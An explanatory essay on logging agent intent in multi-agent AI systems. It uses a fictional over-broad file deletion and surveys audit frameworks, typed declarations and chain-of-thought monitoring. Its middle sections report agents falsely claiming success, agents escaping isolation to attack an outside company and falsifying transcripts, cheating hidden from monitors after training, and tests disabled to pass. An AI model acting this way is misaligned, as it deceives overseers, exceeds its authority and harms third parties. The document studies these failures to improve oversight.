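# Structured logs of agent intent in multi-agent AI systems

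## What multi-agent systems record, and what an auditor needs

In a structured log of agent intent, an AI agent records what it is about to do, and to which object, before it acts. It does so in fixed fields that software can check. Few systems keep such a log. When several agents share a task, the usual evidence of their intent is the messages they sent one another. People disagree about whether those messages can serve as an audit trail, meaning a record that lets someone outside the system reconstruct what happened, check it against rules and assign responsibility.

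An agent is a language model working in a loop: it proposes an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. The model only produces text, so ordinary software, called the harness, has to do everything else. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) describe this division of labour in *EPISTEME*, a paper on coding agents: "The model decides; the harness acts." The harness runs the loop, carries out the actions and can write records that the agent cannot edit.

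A tool call is the agent's request that the harness do something, such as run a command, change a file or query a database. It has an exact form, a tool's name plus arguments. In an example from OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common formats for monitoring data, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model responds with a call to the get_weather tool with the location set to Paris, and the tool returns "rainy, 57°F".

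The conversation is the free text around such calls: what agents write to users, to one another and in any reasoning they make visible. A log is the record software writes during a run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes agent logs as semi-structured. Some details, such as which model ran and which step belongs under which, are recorded in a fixed form, while the contents, such as questions, retrieved documents and model messages, are mostly free text. A schema defines the fixed form by listing the fields a record must have and the values each field may take, as for a bank transfer form.

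### The deleted exports

A fictional case is the example from here on. An analyst asks her company's assistant to remove last week's temporary exports, which are files she copied out of a database to make charts. The assistant is a coordinating agent with no access to the file store, so it passes the job to a storage agent, writing that the user no longer needs last week's temporary exports and wants them cleaned up. The storage agent writes one line of visible reasoning, which is that the temporary exports are in exports/tmp and can be deleted. It then sends the harness a tool call to delete every file from the past seven days whose path begins with exports/tmp.

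Two folders match. The first, exports/tmp, holds the analyst's 38 files, and the second, exports/tmp-audit, holds 23 files that the finance team put there for an outside accountant. The harness deletes all 61 files. The storage agent reports that last week's temporary exports are gone, and the coordinating agent relays this to the analyst. On Thursday, the accountant asks where the finance team's files are.

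Someone who reads only the conversation finds a request, a hand-off and two reports of success, and almost nothing in them is false. The number 61 and the second folder never appear. "Remove", "cleaned up" and "gone" could describe a move to an archive as well as a deletion. The reader also can't tell whether anyone had given the storage agent authority over finance's files, or whether the agent listed the folders before it deleted anything.

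What went wrong depends partly on whether the agent checked. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a parallel case in which a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation under a certain name, and a search returns two. The request assumes that exactly one reservation fits. To determine what the agent was entitled to believe, the paper defines σ as the set of all states of the world that could have produced what the agent observed, and φ as the set of states in which the claim is true. The evidence entails the claim if σ lies wholly inside φ, refutes it if the two sets do not overlap, and otherwise leaves it open. Here, finding two reservations refutes the claim that exactly one fits. The agent may then cancel only after it has established which reservation is the right one, the user has told it which one, or it has disclosed its doubt while the cancellation can still be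 undone.

If the storage agent had listed the folders, it had evidence of more than one set of temporary exports and deleted anyway. If it never looked, it didn't know how many sets there were and guessed. An investigator would want to treat these as different failures, but couldn't tell from the conversation which one occurred.

The agents' reports of success add little. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, set agents to cancel subscriptions on platforms that put obstacles in the way. In 184 of the 440 obstructed episodes that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled. Most of these false reports came from small open models, including 108 from a single very small one, so the rate doesn't show what a leading model would do. But an auditor who has only the agent's report, like those users, can't tell whether the task was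 done.

A transcript can also mislead when the model has done nothing wrong. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an agent decides to open a support ticket, the ticket service creates it, and the agent's process dies before it saves the result. The transcript rebuilt after the restart may omit the call or show a request with no answer, even though the ticket is in the queue. Similarly, two responses in a transcript may mean that a tool ran twice or that one run left two records.

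Observing the machine directly avoids some of these problems. *ExecWeave* (2026) compares the records that different observers would make of one run in which a main agent delegates work to a sub-agent. An observer inside the agent framework can record prompts, delegation, tool names and arguments, but nothing beyond the point where the framework connects to the model or the tool. An observer in the operating system can record every process, file change and network connection, but process numbers don't show whether the main agent, the sub-agent or an unrelated program was responsible. In the exports case, this observer would record the 61 deletions but could not attribute them to the analyst. *ExecWeave* concludes that a log should never merge what an agent reported with what was observed on the machine. From here on, "effects" means only the changes an action made, as observed by the harness.

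### Four things that go by the name of intent

Asked what the storage agent intended, researchers in this field would give at least four answers, because they use the word for different things.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, use "intent" to mean the user's purpose. They distinguish whether an action followed the rules, for instance on budget and permitted files, from whether it did what the user wanted. The first question has a yes-or-no answer that a system can predict beforehand and confirm afterwards. They argue that the second can only be estimated, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind, and later feedback measures what people will tolerate more than what they originally meant. They therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google that cryptographically ties an agent's purchases to a person's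 authorization. They accept its engineering, which binds such things as amount, merchant and time window. Their standard of proof is strict, and in most offices the analyst's word that she meant her own 38 files would settle the matter. Their strictness matters more when the request was vague even to the person who made it.

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, use "intent" to mean the agent's reason for choosing an action. They describe two investigations of the same database fault in which the tool calls are identical. In one, the agent checks a network component called the listener because it plans to go through the layers from the top down; in the other, it checks the listener because it spotted a telltale code in the error message. Vispute and Kadam want agents to record the reason in a field when they choose the action, but they concede that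 this field holds only what the agent reports about its reasoning, which may be a rationalization. They also mention an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region while its tool call specified Ashburn.

Bobadilla and colleagues also ask for a reason, but add a declared type of action. Their harness runs a shell command only after the model has picked one of seven labels: collect-info, test-hypothesis, verify, setup, change-state, revert or cleanup. A short, fixed list like this is called a closed vocabulary, and it lets software check the label against the command's effects. If the agent picks a read-only label and a file changes, the harness records a contradiction, meaning that the effects prove the declaration false. The storage agent might well choose "cleanup", but that label covers only temporary files that the agent itself created. The correct label is "change-state", which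 would be accurate whether the command affected 38 files or 61.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) use "intent" most narrowly in *Agent Flight Recorder*, where the intent field holds only the proposed tool call and its arguments. Separate fields record what actually ran, what changed and which agent requested the call. They deliberately leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between providers and versions, logging it raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and a provider's contract may forbid it.

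| Sense of "intent" | In the case of the exports | What could show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| The user's purpose | Remove the analyst's own 38 files | Nothing conclusive; her later word is the best evidence |
| The agent's reason | The user no longer needs the files | Nothing directly, though the agent's behaviour may make it implausible |
| The declared kind of act | change-state | The effects |
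| The proposed tool call | Delete recent files whose path begins with exports/tmp | The harness's own copy of the request |

All four can differ in a single run. The storage agent's reason may be sincere and its label correct, and the harness may execute the call exactly as written, yet the analyst still does not get what she wanted. The fault is visible only in the tool call, and only to a reader who knows that a folder called tmp-audit exists. Much of what follows concerns typed declarations, which are statements of intent that an agent makes before an action, in fields set by a schema. Whether they work depends on which row of the table the fields are supposed to capture.

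"Target" has a similar but smaller problem. In auditing, it means the object that an action affects. The Cloud Auditing Data Federation (CADF) standard, which the industry body DMTF published in 2014, uses it this way. IBM's *Introduction to Cloud Auditing using CADF Event Model and Taxonomy* (2013) defines the target as the resource on which an action was performed, was attempted or is pending, according to the event's observer. The documentation of OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, lists the target among the six attributes that every CADF event must have, along with the event type, observer, initiator, action and outcome. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a system for policing fleets of agents, applies the same idea, with separate fields for the action type and the target object.

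Here a target is always the object an action is meant to affect, named so that software can identify it, as in exports/tmp/ (with the closing slash) rather than "the temporary exports". Elsewhere the word can mean a desired result. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of tools for creative work with AI, uses "settled targets" to describe what users have when they already know what they want to end up with. An operations team might likewise have a target of keeping its disks under 80 percent full. If a log allowed both meanings, an agent could enter "free up space" in the "target" field, and the record would look complete without identifying the object to be changed.

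### What a defensible audit requires

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out what evidence an auditor needs from the verdict the auditor has to deliver. It treats accountability as the goal, auditability as the system property that makes accountability possible, and auditing as the process of achieving it. It defines a verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is the context in which it took place, ν is the finding on whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the responsible party or chain of parties, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record (a different σ from the set of states above). Each part depends on a separate condition.

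1. Recoverable actions: the record holds enough about each action to reconstruct it. A line reading "storage agent called delete", with no path, fails.
2. Coverage of the whole run, including retries, refusals, approvals and hand-offs. If the harness had blocked a wider deletion a minute earlier, the auditor would need to see that attempt too.
3. Checkable policies: software can decide from the record whether a rule held. "No agent deletes another team's files without approval" is beyond checking if the record has no field for the files' owner.
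4. Attributable responsibility: the delegation chain, the sequence of requests that links a user to an action, runs unbroken from the 61 deletions through both agents to the analyst.
5. Trustworthy evidence: nobody could have altered the record unnoticed, which is the purpose of tamper-evident storage. A log that the storage agent can edit proves little about the storage agent.

Under the condition on policies, a check can return "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". "Undecidable" means that the record lacks something the rule depends on, which Nian and colleagues state as a short theorem about missing fields. A log can also fall short on coverage. In one of their scenarios, an agent queries customer records and sends an email, and the log includes both steps. But it omits the first draft that a policy check blocked, the rewrite, and the human approval that followed, so an auditor cannot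 tell a clean run from a successful attempt to get round the rules.

The framework's designers admit that it has limits. It handles only structural rules, such as "this tool requires prior approval", and not rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. They argue only informally that five conditions are enough. Their evidence comes from tools they built themselves, and they have not yet run a complete audit of a deployed system.

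None of the five conditions mentions motive, so a log could in principle meet them all without recording why any agent acted. Nian and colleagues want logs to record policy-relevant actions: tool calls, file operations, approvals and delegations. A log needs to include reasons only when a rule refers to them, such as a rule that allows deletion solely for the purpose the user stated. Much of the disagreement over intent logs is about how many rules are of this kind.

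### What agent logs hold today

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), written for the software company JFrog, states that a modern harness records a run in full, including prompts, chain of thought, replies, and tool calls with their arguments and results. The log format it proposes requires less. A session log must identify the session and the harness and contain at least one event with a time. The field for the parent session, the session that started the current one, is optional, so the storage agent's log could conform to the format and contain nothing to connect it to the coordinating agent. The signed statement that accompanies finished work must name an accountable owner, but its field for intents is optional.

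OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a schema still in development, takes a similar approach. A record of one agent's invocation must include the kind of operation and the model provider. It should include the agent's name if available, and token counts are recommended. Messages are "opt-in", so they are recorded only if somebody chooses to collect them. Anyone planning to use the conversation as an audit trail should first check that the system is storing it.

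Wang and colleagues provide the broadest view of the research, reviewing 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and comparing sixteen approaches to producing agent logs. These approaches commonly record inputs, outputs, timings and the context of each step, but much more rarely record reasoning or permissions. Wang and colleagues name two that keep reasoning, one of them Vispute and Kadam's, and three that keep information about permissions. They explain that software can capture inputs and outputs by monitoring a run, whereas developers have to build a system to expose reasons and permissions and tie them to particular actions.

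Wang and colleagues found a similar imbalance in where logging takes place. Most approaches record in detail what a single agent does, and fewer track how one agent's work connects to another's. Most also log from inside the agent's own framework, and only a few combine this with observation from outside. They conclude that a longer trace is not necessarily more useful, because later analysis cannot faithfully restore what the log omitted.

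The survey covers published research and excludes industrial documentation, so it does not measure what companies run. Kainan and Hershman's account suggests that commercial coding tools keep more of the model's reasoning than the academic systems do. There is less reason for optimism about permissions and hand-offs, because even Kainan and Hershman's own format makes the link to a parent session optional.

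A typical log of the deleted exports would probably contain the delete call, its arguments, its result and the number of tokens it used. From this, an auditor could establish that the storage agent deleted 61 files. The log might or might not include the hand-off from the coordinating agent, and it most likely would not include the reason for the deletion or the permission for it.

There are three main views on what to do about this:

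- Keep the conversation: the free text already holds the fullest account of what the agents meant, so the thing to do is store all of it and get better at reading it.
- Require typed declarations: before each action an agent should state the kind of act and the target in fixed fields, so that the harness can compare the statement with the effects.
- Record acts and authority but not motives: a log should hold what each agent did, to what and with whose permission, and leave out the reasons, which nobody can verify.

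## The case for keeping the conversation as the record

Keeping the conversation as the record requires little of the agents, which go on writing to one another as they do now. The harness stores every message and all visible reasoning alongside the tool calls. The argument for this approach is that nobody can foresee which fields an investigation will need, and that prose preserves doubts, alternatives and context that fields drop. Its other premises are that language models can now read records that are too long for people, and that software can extract structure from the text later, once investigators know what they need to find out.

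### Questions that nobody foresaw

A real investigation gives the best support for the premise about foresight. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research reconstructed the episode in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

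If OpenAI had designed an intent log for these agents in June, the log would plausibly have had fields for the command, the target machine and the stage of the task. But the investigators needed to know who was coordinating whom, why agents with a narrow test to pass attacked an outside company, and what agents meant when they called themselves "poisoned". A poisoned agent had already seen the answer to its task by illegitimate means and expected the grader to disqualify it. No schema written in June could have included "poisoned" as a permitted value, because the agents only started using the word in July. Because METR had the text of the messages, it could create categories afterwards, sort the messages into them and estimate that by the afternoon of July 11 about 60 percent of the traffic concerned the attack.

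The deleted exports raise the same problem on a small scale. The accountant might ask whether anyone had told either agent that the folder exports/tmp-audit existed. Few designers would think to add a log field for that, but a search of the messages would show whether anyone had mentioned it there.

Software can extract structured fields from text at any time, but it can't recover the original text from those fields. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* bases a design for agents' long-term memory on this point, and the design would also suit an audit trail. One process only adds to a source record. Another reads that record for a stated purpose and writes a structured store, marking each item with its origin, the version of the extraction software and the version of the schema. When the schema changes, the software rebuilds the store from the source, which still contains any details that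 rewriting it in place would have lost.

This is a strong argument for storing the text, but it isn't a reason to leave out fields. The text is also incomplete. In the exports case, nobody wrote down the number 61, so it couldn't be extracted from the messages later.

### What prose keeps

METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. A purpose field such as "gather information" would not have distinguished between these motives. The transcripts also showed agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and then giving reasons for joining it. Anyone assigning responsibility would treat these agents differently from ones that never noticed the limit.

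If the storage agent had added "there is also a tmp-audit folder, probably the same thing" to its one line of reasoning, an investigator would know that the agent had looked and then guessed. An agent filling in a target field might enter exports/tmp whether or not it had noticed the other folder.

Agents can record such doubts in prose, but they don't always do so. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of how agents communicate, Liu (2026) points out that a message of limited length may omit uncertainty and alternative hypotheses. The premise is therefore about what free text can record, and how much a conversation actually records depends on how much the agents write.

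### Language models as readers

Keeping the conversation as the record has become more practical because software can now interpret text that nobody has time to read. Three people could not have read METR's material closely in their six days at OpenAI. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Extracting categories after the fact worked, but some were coarser than the investigators wanted. Their classifier was especially bad at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories.

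According to the news site The Decoder, METR has asked that future investigators get more access, including complete transcripts and the ability to run classifiers over training data. Investigators could then answer questions that people would ask only after an incident, for instance how often similar incidents had occurred during training.

Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, provide a narrower test with better measurements. They built 100 simulated phone calls to an electricity company. On each call, one model plays a customer with two to four requests, such as switching to paperless billing or recording a payment. The voice agent under test has sixteen tools, most of them for reading or changing the customer's account. Fourteen systems took every call three times, which made 4,200 calls. To pass, an agent had to do three things:

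- use no account tool and disclose nothing before it had verified the caller;
- make exactly the expected account changes, in order and with the right values;
- meet the task's other requirements, such as quoting a payment plan before creating it.

Code can check tool calls easily, but speech is harder to check because people can say the same thing in different ways, such as "sixty-five fifty-two" and "sixty-five dollars and fifty-two cents" for the same payment. The researchers' code-based checker, which used text patterns and a parser for spoken numbers, sometimes mistook a postal code for a quantity, or a number of payments for a number of months. They instead used a language model that reads the transcript together with the recorded tool calls and results.

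Before the main run, Meyer and colleagues compared language models with code on 744 checks from 97 calls. One model agreed with the code on 99.1 percent of checks and another on 98.9 percent. Across the 15 disagreements, the models were right 7 times and the code 8 times. All the code's errors came from misread speech, while the models overlooked evidence or gave verdicts that contradicted the evidence they quoted. The models did about as well as the code without anyone having to anticipate every way of saying a number. Meyer and colleagues add that agreement between two fallible methods is not the same as accuracy.

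The form of the question mattered as well. The model agreed with the code on 76 of 88 calls when it received the requirements as ordinary prose, and on 85 when it received explicit checks that each named the value, the tolerance, the topic and the part of the conversation to look at. The evidence shown to the model also changed, so the wording may not account for all of the improvement. This fits the case for free text, because the structure is in the question, which an investigator can write after the conversation has been recorded.

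The researchers also audited verdicts from the main run. They found no wrong verdicts in a sample of 72 calls. Among 116 suspected errors, they found 43 calls that the model had wrongly failed and one that it had wrongly passed. These numbers don't give an overall error rate because the researchers looked hardest where they already suspected errors. The most common cause of the wrong verdicts was an outdated interruption marker in the record, so even a good reader needs an accurate record.

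Another result shows why the record has to keep the tool calls alongside the words. The simulated customers said they were satisfied on 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54.2 percent) had failed. A customer could hear that a payment was recorded but couldn't see whether a tool had recorded the right amount.

### Checking rules written in plain language

The framework of Nian and colleagues does not cover rules that depend on meaning. If a language model can apply rules written in English, an auditor could check many of them against free text. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, built a small model for this purpose that works in four steps.

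1. A person or another model splits each rule into yes-or-no questions that a human auditor could answer from the record alone. "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" qualifies. Whether the response complies with all relevant securities regulations is too broad.
2. The checker reads the context and the agent's reply or action once, and keeps the result of that reading in memory.
3. Each question then branches off from the stored reading. The branches have no access to one another, so the answer to one question is the same whether it comes alone or with 999 others.
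4. At the end of each branch, the checker gives probabilities for "yes", "no" and "not applicable".

The checker can check a record of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 1,000 questions in 1.8 seconds on a single high-end processor.

In the exports case, an auditor could ask whether the storage agent had reported how many files it deleted, and the answer would be no. If the auditor asked whether all the files belonged to the analyst, the answer should be "not applicable", because the record doesn't name their owners. That label covers both rules that don't apply and records that don't contain the answer. An auditor would want to pursue the second case, which is the only one that matches what Nian and colleagues call "undecidable". Pitis and colleagues suggest checking a rule's preconditions as separate questions to tell the two apart.

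The checker got 88.8 percent of verdicts right on invented conversations under rules from three regulations it had trained on, and 77.7 percent on two regulations new to it. GPT-5.4, a much larger general model, scored 83.9 and 75.5 percent on the same tests. On a set of 543 dialogues with about 14 rules each, the checker reached an F1 score of 0.885, where 1 would mean no missed violations and no false alarms. Passing its three most likely violations to a larger model raised the score to 0.946.

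Results were worse on real calls about insurance benefits. Even the best trained checker approved about 20 percent of the actual violations, mostly with high confidence, so sending only the doubtful cases to a person would catch few of these errors. The researchers therefore recommend the method for monitoring and escalation, but not as the sole means of enforcement. An investigator working after the event has no two-second limit and can use a far larger model, but would still have to measure how many violations that model misses.

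### What visible reasoning adds

The strongest reason to keep the agents' reasoning, and not just their messages, is that the reasoning helps reveal cheating. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a separate model to monitor coding agents for cheating, such as gaming the tests that graded their work. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the monitor caught substantially more cheating when it read the agents' reasoning than when it saw only their actions, even though it was weaker than the agents.

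In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why a model's written reasoning can reveal its intent. First, developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so the reasoning may still contain things that training has discouraged in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Second, hard tasks require the model to write out some of its reasoning. Within a single step, computation runs through a fixed number of layers, and the model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it as text and reading it again. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues warn that this guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears, which may not include the incriminating part.

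Later results are mixed. Two of them support the 2025 finding:

- *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) had monitors look for answers that misleading material had corrupted. With false alarms held to 5 percent, a monitor reading one model's reasoning caught 46 percent of the corrupted decisions. From anything else it read, it caught at most 18 percent. Corruption that a model never mentioned was always harder to detect.
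- *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers several times, also found monitors much weaker when they saw only actions. In several examples the final answer left out an explanation that was still explicit in the reasoning.

In other studies, the reasoning added little. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model in coding environments that rewarded cheating, then tested it on tasks it could pass only by cheating. Seeing the reasoning made no difference for the two stronger of their three monitors. The weakest did better with it on one set of tasks and worse on another. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a monitor that correctly identified which answers had changed in response to a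 hint from an authority, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

An agent's reasoning may help a monitor most when the action looks innocent. Code that special-cases a test is incriminating by itself, and a capable monitor can recognise it. A command to delete recent files under exports/tmp looks the same whether the agent was careless, misinformed or reckless, so the reasoning would matter more in that case.

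### The audited party writes the text

The obvious objection to a conversational record is that the agents under investigation wrote it. Baker and colleagues found that when they trained agents hard against a monitor that read the agents' reasoning, the agents kept cheating but their reasoning came to look harmless. Mild pressure at first improved both ability and behaviour, but nobody knows how much pressure is safe. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that an operator can cause the same effect without training anything, because a harness that reruns a task until the monitor raises no warning selects for runs that the monitor can't read.

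Training can damage the record even when nobody trains against a monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that badly specified rewards led models either to treat the rewarded behaviour as the task or to shorten their reasoning and cheat in the output. A stronger monitor raised two detection scores by an average of only 0.09 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

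The text may also turn into advocacy. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models to follow a written set of rules, then rewarded them for answering harmful requests phrased as maths problems. In 92 percent of the resulting harmful answers, the models' reasoning included the argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34 percent for a model that had not been trained on the rules. An auditor who took such reasoning at face value would be misled, but one who looked for agents arguing that their rules don't apply would find evidence of it.

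The agents in the Hugging Face attack altered some of their own transcripts. They wrongly thought that the scorer would read the transcripts, so they researched ways to falsify them. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications. All were small, but some made it look as if an agent had run a different command from the real one, so the tool calls in a transcript can be unreliable as well as the prose.

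Defenders of the conversation can reply that the objection applies to forms too, since agents would also fill in their own declarations, unless something outside the agent checks them. They can also point to the Hugging Face case, where the agents discussed the tampering at length, and their messages and reasoning were among the main evidence of it. But agents who expected investigators to read those messages might have been less open. The text isn't necessarily useless, but an auditor also needs a second record that the agents can't write or alter.

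### Agents may stop writing to one another

A conversational record also assumes that agents will keep communicating in human language. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that they shouldn't have to. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and many states can lead to the same sentence. The receiving agent therefore can't recover the sender's state, and errors build up over many exchanges.

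The cost argument is simpler. To send a message, one model generates it token by token, and the other then has to process every token again. Liu estimates that this roughly doubles the cost of generating the message alone. But a model that reads or writes text already stores its intermediate results for each token, in what engineers call a key-value cache. If both agents run the same model, the sender can hand over the cache and the receiver can carry on from there. Liu gives the condition under which this saves time:

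t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject

Transferring the cache is faster when the time saved on writing and rereading exceeds the total time needed to set up the transfer, send the cache (its size, S, divided by the connection speed, B), convert it if the models differ, and load it into the receiver. Two copies of one model on the same machine, with a long shared context, may well meet this condition, while a short message over a slow network may not. Compression helps, and *KVMARK* (2026) cites a method that keeps only 10 to 20 percent of the positions in the cache.

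Whether the receiver uses what it gets is a separate question, which Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by swapping caches. First they gave the sender made-up facts that the receiver needed to answer four-way multiple-choice questions. On their main model, the receiver answered essentially every question correctly with the right cache, but only 23 to 25 percent with a cache built from irrelevant facts, about what guessing would give. Then they used standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problems alone. On their main family of models, swapping in the cache from a different question changed accuracy by less than the 2.8-point gain that the system's developers had reported.

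So the method carries real content when the receiver lacks information, as it does in delegation. The storage agent knows nothing about the analyst's request until the coordinating agent passes it on. If the coordinating agent passed on a cache, the log would still contain the analyst's request, because a person writes it, and the delete command, because the harness needs its exact form. But the log would record the hand-off as a block of numbers at best. An auditor could see that something had passed between the agents but couldn't tell whether the coordinator had asked for the deletion of the analyst's files or of everything temporary. The visible reasoning could disappear too if models reason in internal states, which Korbak and colleagues list as a threat to monitoring.

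This is not yet common practice. Liu describes text as the typical medium for multi-agent systems, and the alternative requires access to the internals of both models, which a company that rents models from several providers usually doesn't have. But the incentive to use it is strongest where one operator runs many copies of the same model, and such a system can produce many hand-offs.

For systems that need strict auditing, Liu recommends a hybrid in which the sender attaches a short visible commitment to the cache. The two must be linked cryptographically so that nobody can swap either one unnoticed, and the visible text must match what the cache conveys. Liu leaves tests of that match to future work. The visible text would have to state briefly what the sender wants done and to what, which is already close to a typed declaration.

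## The case for typed declarations, and how a schema for them is built

A tool call doesn't record why the agent made it. Bobadilla and colleagues illustrate this with a shell command that comments out line 22 of a test file, so that the line no longer runs, and then runs the tests. An agent that has been asked to make a failing test pass might send this same command either to find out whether line 22 causes the failure or to switch off a check that its code can't pass.

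Companies now monitor agents with permission rules that match the text of commands, logs that a reviewer reads later, and language models that look for suspicious behaviour. Bobadilla and colleagues argue that none of these can reliably recover a purpose that the command doesn't contain. Text matching is also weak because there are unlimited ways to write a harmful shell command. They propose typed declarations, which require the agent to state what kind of act a command is, and why, before it runs. The declaration may be false, but it is recorded, so the harness can compare it with what happened.

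*The Concept*, a page on the website of Martin Monperrus, one of the designers of EPISTEME, argues for looking at tool calls, whereas researchers who want to understand models mostly study their internals or their written reasoning. An agent affects the world only through its tool calls, so a system whose calls carry no intent is opaque where it matters most.

The argument for fixed fields is that software can reliably judge small pieces of data but not programs. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general method for deciding how programs will behave, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever touch an unapproved file. But software can check whether a record names an unapproved file by looking it up. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026), a paper from the company Mashin, describes a programming language built on this difference. A program in this language can't act directly, so it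 produces an intent with four parts (action, target, parameters and context). The software that runs the program checks the intent against the rules, decides whether to allow it, deny it or hold it for a person, and logs that decision before taking any action. The log therefore includes blocked attempts, which ordinary logs often miss. A company can also test a proposed rule on last month's intents to see what it would have stopped.

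*The Gatekeeper Knows Enough* (Abebayew, 2025) applies a similar idea to coding agents. To delete an object, the agent enters "delete" in that object's request field instead of writing a delete command. Trusted code then validates the request, logs it and carries it out. In both designs the declaration is the instruction, so the agent can't declare one thing and order another. But the agent can do only what the designers gave it a field for, and a request to delete something still doesn't include the agent's reason.

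### How EPISTEME checks a declaration

EPISTEME, built at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, leaves the agent free to write any shell command and puts a separate declaration beside it. An ordinary shell tool takes one argument, the command. EPISTEME's takes two more, a type and a reason, and the harness handles each call in five steps:

1. It checks that the declaration is well formed.
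2. It runs the command.
3. It compares the workspace, the folder in which the agent works, before and after the command, and notes every file that changed.
4. It compares the declared type with those changes and notes each problem as a "finding".
5. It adds an entry to a journal, with the agent's declaration next to the harness's own observations.

The harness doesn't run the command if the type is missing or isn't one of the seven permitted values, or if the reason is shorter than 20 characters. The model receives an error that identifies the problem and has to send the call again, and the rejected attempt stays in the journal. The length rule excludes blank reasons but not much else. For example, "cleaning up the files" would pass, at 21 characters.

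The seven types differ in how much an agent risks by choosing them:

| Declared type | What the agent claims to be doing | Effects that prove the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| collect-info | Looking at something in order to understand it | Any file changed |
| test-hypothesis | Running an experiment to confirm or refute a belief | Any file changed |
| verify | Rerunning a known check on finished work | Any file changed |
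| setup | Preparing the environment | None given in the paper |
| change-state | Making a lasting change that is part of the requested work | None given in the paper |
| revert | Undoing an earlier change that proved wrong | The call touched a file that no earlier change-state call had changed |
| cleanup | Removing temporary files that the agent created | The call created or modified a file, or deleted one that the agent didn't create |

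An agent that labelled every command "change-state" would therefore never produce a contradiction. But it would be declaring a change in every entry, and a reviewer could easily notice that an agent asked to look something up had declared forty changes.

Findings are graded as contradictions, warnings or protected findings. A warning means the call looks suspicious but nothing disproves the declaration. For example, a command declared read-only may contain "rm", which deletes files, or a declared change may have altered nothing. A protected finding flags any change to a file the operator has marked as protected, such as the tests, whatever type the agent declared.

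The text of a command triggers at most a warning, because the text alone doesn't prove what the command did. Running "rm" on a file that doesn't exist changes nothing, and a Python script can overwrite a file without containing any word that suggests it. A protected finding doesn't block the change either, because tests are sometimes wrong and an agent may be right to correct one, but a reviewer should still see the edit.

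In the paper's example, the agent declares the line 22 command as a read-only experiment and receives all three findings. An honest agent that planned to restore the line afterwards would receive them too. The vocabulary has no type for a temporary edit, because "test-hypothesis" forbids any change and "change-state" is for lasting changes. The contradiction proves that the label was false, but a reviewer still has to work out what the agent was trying to do.

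EPISTEME has two modes. In monitor mode, the harness rejects only ill-formed declarations, runs everything else and records the findings without acting on them. Guardrail mode also refuses any command that the agent declares read-only but whose text contains an operation that changes files. So it blocks commands on the kind of evidence that otherwise merits only a warning. It would stop the line 22 command as declared, but not a Python script that made the same edit.

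In either mode, a contradiction is detected only after the agent has made the change that proves it. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest that a stricter harness could halt the agent or restore the workspace. That would work for local files but not for an email the agent had already sent.

The harness's observations are reliable because it confines the agent. Each command runs in a sandbox with access to the workspace but not to the network, so every lasting effect occurs where the harness can observe it. The journal is outside the sandbox, where the agent can't access it. The harness writes it call by call, so the entries survive if the agent crashes, and an auditor can rerun the checks later without the agent or the model.

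This confinement also limits what EPISTEME can cover. The storage agent in the exports case works on a company file store, not in a sealed folder, so somebody would have to build a similar before-and-after comparison for that store, and another for each database or mail server that agents can use.

### Why file edits escape the type check

Besides the shell, coding agents have dedicated tools for reading, writing and editing files. For these tools, EPISTEME requires a reason but no type. The harness fills in the type, entering "collect-info" for a read and "change-state" for a write or an edit. Because the agent hasn't claimed anything about the type, no effect can contradict the agent. If an agent used the edit tool to comment out line 22, the journal would list an ordinary change. Only the reason, or a protected finding if the operator had protected the test file, would draw attention to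 it.

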